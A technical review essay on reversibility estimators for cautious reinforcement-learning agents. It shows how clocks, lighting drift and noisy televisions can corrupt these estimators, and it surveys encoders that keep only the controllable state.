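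In a separate experiment, without the clock, Rahaman and colleagues used h to train a more careful agent. The agent earned 1 for each step towards the goal and lost 1 for each step away from it. It also lost 0.1 on every step, and 10 if it ran out of time after 30 steps. To make it careful, they subtracted a further 4 whenever η reached 5,000, a threshold they chose by looking at the height of the vase spikes. It broke fewer vases than an agent without this penalty, but it also reached the goal less often. That was partly unavoidable, because they hadn't checked that every goal could be reached without breaking a vase.

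They didn't repeat this with the clock. The clock would push every step over the threshold if its constant were large enough compared with a vase spike. In the simplified network, the clock's constant is 0.38, so any threshold low enough to detect a vase spike of 0.3 would also trigger the penalty at every step.

Suppose that happens, and a vase stands on the direct route to the goal. Going around it takes two extra steps. The gain and loss for distance cancel out over the detour, so the agent loses only whatever the penalty is for two steps.

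| | Cost of breaking the vase | Cost of a two-step detour | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety penalty | 0 | 0.2 | Break the vase, by 0.2 |
| Penalty, no clock | 4 | 0.2 | Go around, by 3.8 |
| Penalty, clock triggers it at every step | 0 more than any other step | 8.2 | Break the vase, by 8.2 |

The penalty now makes the agent 41 times keener to go through the vase than it was with no penalty at all. It won't refuse to move, either. Wandering about for 30 steps without getting any closer costs 133, while walking straight to a goal six steps away costs 18.6. (These sums ignore the discount of 0.99 per step, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.)

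A designer who knew about the clock could raise the threshold by the size of the shift it causes. This would work as long as the shift is constant and the spikes remain. A clock that ticks evenly is the easiest case to correct, and fading light is unlikely to be as regular.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the drift mattered. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid holds a tomato plant that loses 2% of its full moisture at every step. The agent waters the plant in its current cell, restoring its moisture to 100%, but a plant that dries out completely dies permanently. The observation includes the moisture levels, which the researchers warn in a footnote are a strong signal of time that might distract the model.

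The learned h rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one, and the size of the drop closely followed the moisture gained. A reward derived from h, after subtracting its recent average rise, resembled one a person might have designed. As a reversibility score, though, h registers gradual drying as movement in one direction even while every plant can still recover. A plant can go 50 steps without water before anything permanent happens to it, and h rises throughout.

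### Turf and Sokoban

Grinsztajn and colleagues trained their precedence estimator on images in two of their environments, Turf and Sokoban, neither of which has distractors. Turf is a 10 × 10 pixel image, with a blue pixel for the agent, a pink one for the goal, green for grass and grey for a stone path. Only the agent's position and the grass it has spoiled change, so the agent causes every difference between two frames.

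The estimator worked well in these clean conditions. With the penalty from Reversibility-Aware Exploration, an agent learned to stay on the stone path, while the same agent without it did not avoid the grass. The filter from Reversibility-Aware Control, trained beforehand on recordings of a random policy, kept the agent off the grass throughout training but slowed its learning. These results are averages over ten runs.

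In Sokoban, the estimator learned from 20 million pairs of frames drawn from 100,000 random trajectories. An agent with the penalty learned to consistently solve all 1,000 test levels and outperformed the same agent without it. Grinsztajn and colleagues also found that varying the training window from 15 steps to the maximum of 120 made no difference. This may not hold in other environments, because Sokoban has no cycles like the moving shadows that make a short window risky.

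Two pole-balancing experiments used four numbers as the observation: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed. In the harder experiment, a policy that moved at random, except when the filter rejected a move, kept the pole up for what the paper describes as a seemingly infinite time, in episodes capped at 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The estimator had learned from random episodes that lasted 20 steps on average. The order of events can be an excellent guide to what an agent can undo, provided the observation contains little else that reveals the order.

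The threshold experiment in Turf gives an idea of how much interference the filter could tolerate. Grinsztajn and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the agent learned faster with lower ones. They write that the agent spoils no grass only when the threshold is above 0.2, but they also report no spoiled grass at 0.2 itself, both in their main experiment and in a figure caption. They consider 0.2 to 0.3 the best range.

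The agent could not reach the goal with a floor above 0.4, so it probably needs some move that scores about 0.4. Suppose a lighting cue favours the true order of neighbouring frames by 73 to 27. The evidence from the cue multiplies the evidence from the game, so the odds behind that score would fall from 0.67 to 0.25 and the score would drop just below 0.2. The filter would then block a move it used to allow, and the agent would be stuck. Even a move with a perfect score of 0.5 falls below 0.2 once the cue favours the true order by more than 80 to 20. In the earlier example of fading evening light, the order of neighbouring frames was readable 99% of the time.

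A weak cue of this sort reduces the odds of every move by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. A step onto the grass still scores lower than a step on stone, and a lower threshold would separate them again. As the cue gets stronger, all the scores approach zero, and the difference between grass and stone becomes smaller than the network's errors.

A clock also undermines the tuning procedure. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest starting the floor at 0.5 in a new environment and lowering it until the agent behaves as desired. If a clock causes every action to score zero, the filter rejects every action at any floor above zero, and the agent can't move. At a floor of zero, the filter rejects nothing, so the agent reaches the goal, crossing the grass if that is shorter. Someone who followed the advice would therefore turn off the safety measure while appearing to calibrate it.

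### Wind

Another experiment by Grinsztajn and colleagues has a disturbance the agent doesn't control, but it tests a different problem. An agent walks around a 6 × 8 grid next to a cliff, and wind pushes it towards the edge with a fixed probability at each step. The agent earns 1 for every step it survives, up to 250, and its policy is random apart from the filter.

Each entry in the table is the average score over 5,000 runs. The first row is for the random policy with the filter off.

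| Floor | No wind | Wind 10% of the time | Wind 20% | Wind 30% | Wind 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 29.2 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 56.0 | 26.7 | 16.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 56.3 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 152.2 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 248.5 | 238.6 | 250 | 250 |

The wind changes where the agent ends up. A step along the edge is harder to reverse on a windy day, so a lower reversibility score is correct. In Ex-BMDP terms, the wind is part of the endogenous dynamics, not the exogenous noise. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can handle a real risk of loss, but it does not show how the filter would handle a harmless change in the scene's appearance.

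Wind and lighting cues require opposite adjustments to the score floor. In still air a floor of 0.1 was enough, but with any wind the agent needed about 0.4 to survive reliably. A lighting cue would require a lower floor, because harmless moves would score less than they should. For a robot working near a drop in both wind and fading light, there might be no suitable floor, and the designer couldn't tell from the scores alone which way to adjust it.

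### An exact-match estimator

Sorstkins and colleagues tested their return-within-K-steps score in the cliff and taxi worlds, where the observation is a table index and contains no noise. Their full method has two other components. The important one is rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than the agent's current estimate. The other is a scaling rule that makes the learning update 10% larger after such an action.

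The full method reduced falls on the cliff from 2.21 per episode to 0.004, and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs in the taxi world from 110 to 0.07. When Sorstkins and colleagues tested the components separately, nearly all of the improvement came from rollback. The reversibility penalty lowered the average return in every combination they tried.

| Other components | Cliff return without penalty | Cliff return with penalty | Taxi return without penalty | Taxi return with penalty |
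|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −399.8 | −427.5 | −1652.9 | −1686.1 |
| Scaling | −398.2 | −424.1 | −1654.2 | −1683.2 |
| Rollback | −174.9 | −181.5 | −551.8 | −567.7 |
| Rollback and scaling | −174.4 | −179.8 | −552.0 | −567.1 |

The first row isn't quite a fair comparison because the plain Q-learning agent, which learns action values by trial and error with no safety component, started with all its value estimates at 0, while every other agent started at −1. In the remaining rows, both agents started at −1, and the penalty still did harm.

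Sorstkins and colleagues suggest that the penalty treats necessary loops as hazards, particularly in the taxi world, where many actions leave the state unchanged. In the cliff world, an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start. If it steps off the cliff directly from the starting square, its state is also unchanged, so an exact-match test would classify the action that loses the most points as reversible.

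The averages also make it doubtful that the score was trained much. The plain agent took 682 steps per taxi trip, on a grid of 25 squares, and made 110 illegal moves. An agent that had kept its knowledge over 100,000 trips would do far better, so the tables seem to have been reset before each episode. Sorstkins and colleagues also call the episodes independent. An average cliff episode lasted 181 steps, and the table has 192 combinations of state and action, so a typical entry would get about one update. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update moves the score from its starting value of 0.1 to 0.109 at most.

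If that is right, the penalty was nearly the same for every action, about 0.54 per step in the cliff task and 0.16 in the taxi task. The comparison would then show that a roughly flat penalty doesn't help, but it would hardly test a penalty based on accurate scores.

### The same estimator on pixels

With camera frames in place of table indices, this would happen however long the program ran, because almost every frame is new. When the program looks up the score for the current frame and a proposed action, it finds no history and uses the starting value, φ₀. Some steps later the deadline passes without a match, and the program lowers that entry by 1% but never uses it again.

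The agent therefore receives a penalty of λ(1 − φ₀) at every step, whatever it does. The pessimistic starting value of 0.1 from the cliff experiments would make setting down a cup look almost as irreversible as smashing it, while the optimistic 0.8 from the taxi experiments would make smashing the cup look quite recoverable. Sorstkins and colleagues found that the best starting value was 0 to 0.1 on the cliff and 0.8 to 0.9 in the taxi. They describe it as a way to encode prior beliefs about risk, and on pixels the score would reflect only those beliefs.

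With a little noise, the estimator fails more slowly. Suppose the taxi program kept one table for all 100,000 episodes, or about 68 million steps, and the observation included one random pixel with 256 possible values. Each of the table's 768,000 entries would get about 89 updates on average. Nearly all of these would record a failure to return, because the pixel would rarely match its earlier value, and a score that started at 0.8 would end up near 0.33. With two random pixels, most entries would get no updates and would stay at 0.8. The extra noise would make the final scores look better only because the program would have fewer updates from which to learn the wrong answer.

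In practice, anyone working with images would use a neural network instead of a table. The network would generalise from one frame to the next, which solves the shortage of data but not the bad labels. If no frame ever recurs exactly, every training label is 0 and the network will quickly learn to predict 0 for everything, so the starting value hardly matters. Replacing the exact match with a tolerance would produce some positive labels, but it would again be hard to choose a distance that is unaffected by the light and still changes when the cup does.

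Rollback doesn't depend on recognising an earlier frame, because the simulator restores the saved state directly. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not be able to do this, and that their conclusions may not apply to learned representations or continuous control.

### Measurements still missing

None of these three papers reports how often a reversibility estimator raises a false alarm when the scene changes but nothing irreversible has happened. None of the experiments varied the lighting in a camera image or trained an agent with a distracted estimator for safety. They also did not measure the damage a clock would do to a penalty or a filter, so from these experiments it can only be calculated.

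The effect of a clock or noise would be easy to measure in Turf. One border pixel could either brighten by 1/120 per step, as a clock, or show static, while the rest of the world stays the same. After training on random trajectories as before, the experiment would measure the share of steps on stone that score below 0.2 and the share of steps on grass that score above it. The theory predicts that the clock will push the first share close to 100% and that the static will leave both shares almost unchanged. Dimming the whole image at several speeds would show how strong a cue can be before the filter fails.

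A second test could vary the number of clock pixels in the vase world from 1 to 49 under each regulariser. With weight decay, the constant added to every step should grow roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. With the squared-change penalty and enough training, one clock pixel should be as harmful as 49.

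## Indirect evidence from video and from exploration experiments

Several groups that were not studying reversibility have run larger experiments on the signals these estimators use. Computer vision researchers trained classifiers to tell whether a video runs forwards or backwards, a task very close to a precedence estimator's. Others put noisy televisions in front of novelty-seeking agents, or changed the background behind a robot to test how well its image encoder handled the change. All of these experiments used richer images than Turf or the vase world.

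### Videos played backwards

Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, collected 180 YouTube clips of 6 to 10 seconds, 25 of which the uploaders had already reversed. They wanted to know whether physics alone gives away the direction of time, so they left out clips with clock hands or traffic lights. Their best method sorts the small patterns of motion in a clip into 4,000 types and trains a classifier on how often each type occurs. In three test sets of 60 clips, it got the direction right 90%, 77% and 75% of the time. (Most of the clips ran forwards, but a habit of answering "forwards" wouldn't have helped, because the method scores each clip in both directions and takes the difference.)

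In a clip of a steam train, the most useful cue was the billowing steam. Steam is irreversible in the physicist's sense, but a kettle boiling in the background does not affect whether a robot can put a cup back.

Wei, Lim and colleagues (*Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, 2018) trained a neural network on far more video and then checked which cues it relied on. Its input was optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. They suspected that it relied on three artificial cues.

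- **Black borders.** About 46% of the clips in one collection of human actions had black bars at the edges. After compression the bars are no longer perfectly black, and their faint flicker produces different flow patterns forwards and backwards. When Wei and colleagues set the bars to pure black, accuracy fell from 98% to 90%.
- **Camera motion.** They grouped the clips on which the network was most confident and found groups in which the camera consistently tilted down or zoomed in. Camera operators follow conventions, so a zoom hints at which way the clip is running. On clips that software could stabilise, removing the camera motion cut accuracy from 88% to 75%.
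- **Compression.** Formats such as H.264 often predict each frame from earlier ones, which might leave a trace of the direction. To test this, they gathered 16,900 shots without such compression and made H.264 copies, encoding one set forwards and the other backwards. They trained and tested on every combination, and accuracy always lay between 58.1% and 59.1%. The network evidently couldn't use the compression.

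They then removed black borders and camera motion from two larger collections. On one, the network still got 81% of clips right, the same as human viewers. On the other, it got 79% right and people got 83%.

The black bars are the most worrying result for precedence estimators. They are not an obvious clock, yet blackening them multiplied the network's errors by five. A precedence estimator learns from the same kind of automatically generated label, so its training also rewards using such cues. Its input also includes information that optical flow mostly leaves out, such as the overall brightness of the room, but it compares two still frames, which don't show which way anything is moving.

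Cleaning the data has limits, because somebody has to identify a cue before removing it, and some cues, such as rising steam, aren't artefacts that software can black out. If the confidence of the network trained on cleaned data matched its accuracy, it would be about 81% sure of a clip's direction on average. Turf's penalty started at 80% confidence, so many ordinary clips would trigger it.

Later work supports the basic idea behind precedence, that motion that undoes itself is hard to put in order. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) reports that people judged the direction of back-and-forth motion correctly only 61.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% to 85.1% for other kinds, such as falling or dividing. The benchmark leaves out the back-and-forth clips because people's answers to them are unreliable, but they would be the most important clips for testing false alarms.

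*Made to Order* (2024) trains a model to sort shuffled frames and maps which parts of the image contribute to the ordering. The training favours one-way changes and disregards the rest, and the test material includes time-lapse footage of clocks. The same preference causes trouble for a precedence estimator, but a designer could use the map to check whether the estimator was responding to the vase or to the clock.

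Another possible remedy is to subtract the effect of ordinary passage of time. *YoCausal* (2026) measures how much less likely a clip is under a video generator when the clip runs backwards. It then compares the average drop for clips with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, with the drop for clips without one, such as a car cruising along. If the same subtraction were used for reversibility, a clock in every clip should add about the same amount to both measurements and cancel out. This wouldn't work with precedence probabilities, because the clock can push both to 1 and leave no difference to measure.

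### A television in the maze

Curiosity methods give an agent a bonus for reaching observations that are new or hard to predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a network predicts the embedding of the next frame, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction.

They tested the bonus in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Without the bonus, the agent never found the goal. With it, the agent typically learned to get there every time.

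Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. No model can predict the next channel, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus for switching. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", whether the embedding came from a random network or from one trained to predict the agent's actions, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. They show these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

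A cautious agent that treated the same prediction error as a danger would leave the button alone and lose nothing by doing so in this maze. A television that changes by itself would be worse for it, because the television would attract a curious agent to the room but keep a cautious one out, even if the cautious agent was supposed to collect cups there. If the screen were always in view, the cautious agent couldn't avoid it, and every action would carry the same penalty.

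The experiment provides less evidence about estimators that don't use prediction error. For these estimators, random channels are independent noise, which disrupts a return test but doesn't affect a precedence estimator on average. Surprise is also a poor measure of damage, because an agent that has broken a hundred vases can accurately predict what will happen when it drops another.

Seven years later, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still called robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. It proposes rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions rather than their error, because static never becomes more predictable. This suits a curious agent but would work badly as a warning signal for a cautious one. Once the agent has learned what happens to dropped vases, its predictions stop improving, so it would lose the warning about vases as well as the response to static.

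### Judging whether two views are close

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, tried to avoid the television problem by rewarding distance instead of surprise. Their network predicts whether two observations are within k steps of each other. It trains on pairs of frames from the agent's own recordings, labelled near if they are at most k steps apart and far if they are separated by more than a larger limit. This kind of learned nearness could replace pixel distance in a return test.

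During an episode, the agent keeps up to 200 embeddings of earlier frames in memory. It scores how near the current frame is to each of them and sets C to the 90th percentile of these scores. The bonus is α(β − C), where α and β are constants, so it is large when the current frame is far from nearly everything in memory.

Savinov and colleagues tested this in 3D mazes whose layout and wall textures changed every episode. The agent received a reward of 10 each time it reached the goal within a two-minute limit. In some versions, a television covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In one of these, it showed new static at every step. In the others, it changed only when the agent pressed a button, either to new static or to one of a fixed set of animal pictures. The table gives average scores over 30 training runs.

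| Bonus | No television | Static at every step | New static on button press | One of 30 pictures on button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Nearness network, trained beforehand | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| Nearness network, trained alongside the agent | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
| Area covered, from true coordinates | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 37.4 |

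The agent in the last row gets its bonus from true coordinates, so it can't mistake a new picture for a new place, but it still lost about a third of its score. The television must therefore lower scores partly by interfering with the images the agent uses to steer.

With static at every step, the agent whose nearness network trained alongside it also lost about a third of its score, so its measure of distance seems to have still worked. When the static changed only on a button press, this agent lost more than half its score, while the agent with true coordinates did no worse than under constant static. The same pattern appears in a harder version with the goal further away, where the nearness agent kept 64% of its score under constant static but only 31% when the static changed on a button press. The agent with true coordinates kept about 65% in both cases.

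This is surprising, because Savinov and colleagues designed the method on the assumption that a channel change is only one step away and so should earn no bonus. It probably happens because a picture that stays on the screen carries information about time. Two frames showing the same static pattern must come from the same stretch between button presses, and two frames with different patterns are probably further apart. The network can use this to reduce its training error, and a channel change then looks like a move to a distant place. Static that changes at every step carries no such information.

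A clock should be worse still, because the training labels depend only on how many steps separate two frames, and the network could compute that from the clock readings. If a robot returns to the same spot after 100 steps, the two frames look alike without a clock, and the network will probably classify them as near. A visible clock would let it classify them as far. A return test built on this network would accept quick returns and report everything else as irreversible.

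The network's output also depended on the look of the place where it trained. In a test of how much of the maze the agent explored, the agent scored 475 with a bonus from a network trained in the same maze, 191 with no bonus, and 43 with a bonus from a network trained in a single room with unchanging wall textures. Savinov and colleagues suggest that the different layout and textures caused the low score. Similarly, a robot's nearness network might stop working after the living room is redecorated.

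### How far an embedding moves

An image-based return test works only if harmless changes move the embedding less than real changes do. Experiments with visual distractions come close to measuring this, although the older ones mostly measure how well the agent did its task.

In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) added distractions to six standard simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. They moved the camera, recoloured the objects or put a video in the background, each at a strength from 0 to 1, without changing the physics. They trained agents without distractions, then increased each distraction until the best agents lost half their score. The score halved at a colour strength of 0.6, which shifts each colour channel by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at a camera strength of 0.2, which moves the camera by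 up to 18 degrees. Blending in the new background at a weight below 0.1 also halved the score.

Training with distractions helped agents handle new backgrounds, but only up to a point, and combined distractions did more harm than their separate effects suggested. One of the better agents scored 820 without distractions. With a moderate distraction that changed during the episode, it kept 52% of that score when the distraction affected the camera, 91% for colour and 83% for the background. Multiplying these gives 39%, but with all three at once it kept 13%, barely more than an agent whose camera faced the wrong way. A robot in a living room will usually face several distractions at once too.

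These scores show that the distractions changed the agent's behaviour, but not how far the embedding moved or whether moving an object would have moved it further. The benchmark also omits the most dangerous case for precedence estimators, a distraction that changes in only one direction, such as a clock. Its background videos play to the end and then run backwards, and its colours drift up and down at random within fixed limits, so frames in the wrong order look about as likely as frames in the right order. A precedence estimator could therefore pass this benchmark and still fail when a clock is in view.

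Many robotics researchers have since switched to encoders pretrained on large image collections, but this hasn't solved the problem. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) report in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* that policies built on such encoders fail to generalise even when the scene changes slightly. One of their remedies is to add information about time and task progress to the embedding. This helps a policy distinguish moments that look alike, but in a reversibility estimator the added information would act as a clock.

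Two papers disagree somewhat about how much the background affects the embeddings of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained encoder. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) found that a planner using these embeddings did substantially worse at a simple maze task when the background changed, and that the direction in which the embeddings vary most mainly encodes background and layout. *GIRL* (2026) treats it as known that the embedding changes little with the background and sharply with the posture of the figure in the foreground.

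Both could be right, because they concern different outputs. DINOv2 produces an embedding for each small patch of the image and one summary of the whole image. Toso and colleagues used the patches, and *GIRL* refers to the summary. The embedding of a patch that contains only wallpaper can only encode wallpaper, while the summary can leave it out. The summary would therefore be better for a return test, but it might also leave out a small cup.

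A comparison of distance measures suggests that this risk is real. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) compared pixel distance with distance between DINO embeddings in two simulated tasks with randomly altered backgrounds, counting how many times the robot had to replan before it succeeded. The robot replanned less with embedding distance when opening a box, but less with pixel distance when sliding a brick, possibly because the embedding had discarded the fine spatial detail that sliding required. Masking out the background made the comparison more robust.

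The most direct measurement comes from Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*. They rendered pairs of images from the same simulator state, adding clutter or recolouring the objects in one of them, and compared the embeddings. For a return test, any difference between the embeddings is an error. Their encoder, which marks the important objects but keeps the whole scene, was less sensitive to these changes than the alternatives. Across seven manipulation settings, a policy using it succeeded 59.7% of the time in cluttered scenes, compared with 41.0% for a policy using a standard DINOv2 encoder.

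Low sensitivity isn't enough for a return test, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have no sensitivity but couldn't detect a moved cup or a broken vase. We also need to measure the distance between two images in which only the cup has moved, or only the vase has broken. In the earlier pixel example, a slight brightening of the room contributed 70.6 and a moved object at most 50, a ratio of about 1.4. A return test needs a ratio well below 1, and the paired-image method could measure it for an encoder with one more set of renderings.

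## The theory of representations that keep only what the agent controls

A return test needs an encoder that responds to a moved cup but not to a change in the light. One way to get such an encoder is to train it to predict which action the robot took between two frames. The positions of the gripper and the cup help with this prediction, while the television and the clock don't. If the encoder keeps only what helps to predict actions, a reversibility estimator that uses the encoded states receives no information about the rest of the room.

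Under strict conditions, this provably removes the problem. The conditions matter, though, and some of them exclude clocks.

### What counts as controllable

The formal definition comes from the Ex-BMDP of Efroni and colleagues, in which actions affect the endogenous state s but not the exogenous state e. The model also requires that s and e start independent and that there are finitely many endogenous states. The exogenous state can be arbitrarily large and complicated. Since each image reveals its endogenous state, some function f* maps every image to that state. The aim is to learn f* from images and actions, without state labels.

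A person walking past in the background belongs to e, but one standing in the robot's way belongs to s, because they affect where the robot can go even though it can't move them.

### Predicting the action between two frames

A one-step inverse dynamics model predicts the action from adjacent observations. Training adjusts the encoder f and a predictor p together to minimise the average of

−log p(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+1})).

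Bayes' rule shows why the television drops out. Suppose the robot chooses action a with probability π(a | s). The probability that it took a, given both frames, is

π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(e′ | e) · q(x′ | s′, e′), divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions,

where q is the probability that the hidden state produces image x′. The factors P(e′ | e) and q(x′ | s′, e′) are the same for every action, so they cancel. Only π(a | s) and P(s′ | s, a) remain, and neither contains e. This works equally well for static, fading light and a clock, because the argument never uses how e changes.

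It does require that the robot chose its actions without regard to e, for example at random. If the robot always dusts in the morning and waters the plants in the afternoon, the clock helps to predict its actions, so training favours an encoder that keeps the clock.

The one-step objective has a different weakness: it can discard things the agent does control. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* with six states in a ring. In a similar example, a cup sits on a turntable with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. A robot can turn it one position forward, turn it one position back, or leave it alone (an option the original example lacks). Positions 0 and 3 can both be labelled 0, positions 1 and 4 labelled 1, and positions 2 and 5 labelled 2. A forward turn then always takes label 0 to 1, 1 to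 2 and 2 to 0, a backward turn does the reverse, and leaving the turntable alone keeps the label the same. The three labels are therefore enough to identify every action, so using six would not improve the objective.

A return test on these labels reports a return that didn't happen, which is the opposite of the mistake the clock causes. After three forward turns, the cup is on the far side of the turntable, but the label is the same as at the start, so the test reports that the cup is back where it started.

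### Predicting the first of several actions

Efroni and colleagues avoided such mergers by having a classifier predict the agent's whole path. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, resets the agent to nearly the same starting state, runs one of several fixed sequences of actions and trains a classifier to identify the sequence from the final image. Two sequences that end in the same endogenous state can't be told apart, so the algorithm treats them as one. How much data it needs depends on the number of endogenous states, not on the size of e. But it needs those resets, and it learns a separate encoder for each time step, so it can't directly compare frames from different time steps, as a return test must.

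AC-State, the algorithm of Lamb and colleagues, learns one encoder from a single long recording. It is a multi-step inverse model, which predicts the first action on the way from one frame to another frame k steps later. The objective is the average of

−log p(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k),

with k drawn at random from 1 up to a horizon K. The cancellation works as before, since P(e′ | e) simply becomes the probability of getting from e to e′ in k steps.

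Many encoders minimise this objective, including one that keeps the entire image. AC-State therefore picks the minimiser with the fewest distinct outputs. (In practice it approximates this with a penalty on the information in the embedding, followed by rounding to one of a limited set of codes.)

On the turntable, a longer gap between observations lets the encoder learn to distinguish positions 0 and 3. Suppose the robot starts at 0, acts at random and is observed three steps later. Two action sequences end at position 3, three forward turns or three backward turns, and neither begins by leaving the turntable alone. Seven sequences end at position 0, and three of them begin by leaving it alone. An encoder that distinguishes the two positions can therefore give "left it alone" as the first action a probability of 0 for position 3 and 3/7 for position 0. An encoder that merges them can do no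 better than 1/3 for both, which increases the training error.

Lamb and colleagues' proof generalises this. One half is the cancellation, which shows that the best prediction never requires splitting an endogenous state. The other half uses induction on the number of steps to find, for any two distinct states, a starting point from which the first action differs depending on which of the two the agent later reaches. Together they imply that the smallest optimal encoder is f*, up to the names of the labels, provided that:

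- There are finitely many states and actions. With ten objects that can each be in ten places there are already ten billion states, and Lamb and colleagues accept that this makes a robot handling several objects infeasible.
- Each action has one certain effect on the endogenous state, which a gripper that sometimes slips would violate.
- Everything else changes independently of the actions.
- The agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within D steps, a bounded diameter that rules out irreversible changes.
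- The recordings cover every endogenous state and every action in it, and the robot's choices didn't depend on e.
- The horizon K is long enough, which they took to mean at least D.

The result is also asymptotic, so it describes what perfect training on unlimited data would produce.

### Two floor plans

Levine, Stone and Zhang found in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) that these conditions aren't quite sufficient. Their examples can be pictured as floor plans with one-way doors and a robot that must move at every step.

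In one plan, the left door of the charging room leads to the hall, then the kitchen, then back to the charger. The right door leads to the study and straight back. The robot has a choice only at the charger, because every other room has one exit. No trip between two rooms needs more than three steps, so D is 3. The table shows where the robot can be after leaving the charger.

| Steps since the choice | If it went left | If it went right |
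|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | Study |
| 2 | Kitchen | Charger |
| 3 | Charger | Hall or study |
| 4 | Hall or study | Kitchen or charger |

With a horizon of three, the kitchen and the study never appear in the same row. The predictor is given the number of steps that have passed, so it can predict the first move even if both rooms have the same label. The preference for the smallest encoder then favours merging them, and a robot that carried a cup from the study to the kitchen could be reported as still in the same place. At four steps both rooms appear in the same row, on opposite sides, so the encoder has to distinguish them.

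Levine and colleagues define the witness distance between two states as the smallest number of steps after which either state could occur from a common starting point. They prove that this distance is either infinite or at most 2D² + D. The bound is 21 here, although four steps are enough. They also construct systems where AC-State fails at any horizon up to roughly D²/2, so the worst case grows with the square of D.

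The witness distance is infinite when the dynamics are periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. If a bedroom is added after the study, both loops take three steps. The agent can then be in the hall or the study one step after the charger, in the kitchen or the bedroom after two steps, and only at the charger after three. The hall and the kitchen are never both possible after the same number of steps, however long the horizon. AC-State gives the hall and the kitchen one label, and the study and the bedroom another.

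The correction is to add a latent forward model, which predicts the next label from the current label and action. The method, ACDF, minimises the multi-step error plus the average of

−log g(f(x_{t+1}) | f(x_t), a_t).

If the encoder gives the hall and the kitchen the same label, the same action from that label sometimes leads back to it and sometimes leads to the charger. The forward model can't reliably predict which, so merging the rooms increases its prediction error and the encoder has to separate them. In an image-based maze with periodic dynamics, adding the forward model raised the number of successful training runs from 1 in 20 to 19 in 20.

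ACDF needs both the forward model and the longer horizon. In the plan without the bedroom, the kitchen and the study both lead to the charger, so the forward model can predict the next label perfectly even when one label covers both rooms.

Levine and colleagues describe their counterexamples as edge cases, which seems fair for a household robot. AC-State with a horizon of D should succeed if the agent can stay put in at least one endogenous state, and a robot that is allowed to wait at its charger meets that condition.

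### From encoded states to reversibility

Suppose training has succeeded, and f gives each endogenous state its own label. The best chance of returning to a label then equals φ_K(s, a), the best chance of returning to the endogenous state, regardless of the lighting and the clock. To prove this, let V_j(u) be the best chance of reaching s within j more steps from endogenous state u.

1. Two frames have the same label exactly when they have the same endogenous state. A return to the label and a return to s are therefore one and the same event.
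2. With no steps left the agent can't get anywhere, so V_0(u) = 0.
3. With j steps left, V_j(u) is the largest value, over the actions b, of the sum over u′ of P(u′ | u, b) · [1 if u′ = s, otherwise V_{j−1}(u′)]. The exogenous state appears nowhere in this formula. A policy may consult the clock when it picks b, but it can't do better than the best b.
4. The first action is fixed at a, so the chance of returning is the sum over u′ of P(u′ | s, a) · [1 if u′ = s, otherwise V_{K−1}(u′)]. This is φ_K(s, a).

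If the gripper fails one time in ten while putting the vase back, the score for lifting the vase is 0.9 at both noon and midnight, whereas it was 0 when the observation included the clock.

The proof holds for any correct f, however it is obtained. Assuming that outcomes are certain and the diameter is bounded helps guarantee that training will find f, but the proof doesn't require either assumption.

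These representations help each kind of estimator. Their labels are discrete, so a return test can again use exact matching in a table. For a precedence classifier, the odds R_s · R_e reduce to R_s. However, a classifier trained on recorded behaviour will still report steps that the robot habitually takes in one order as irreversible, because the encoder removes the clock but not the robot's routine.

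An imperfect encoder can bias the return probability in either direction. If it merges endogenous states, every true return still counts, along with some false ones, so the probability can only be too high and the estimator may miss damage. If it splits endogenous states by time of day, some true returns no longer count, so the probability can only be too low, which is again spurious irreversibility.

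### Why clocks remain a hard case

The proof assumed that f recovers the endogenous state that the designer had in mind, but Levine and colleagues show that there can be more than one candidate. Their example amounts to a switch that the robot can flip or leave alone, and a lamp that turns on and off by itself at alternate steps. One valid encoder reports the position of the switch. Another reports whether the switch and the lamp match (up with on, down with off). Leaving the switch alone always changes whether they match, and flipping it never does, so this quantity also responds deterministically to the robot's actions.

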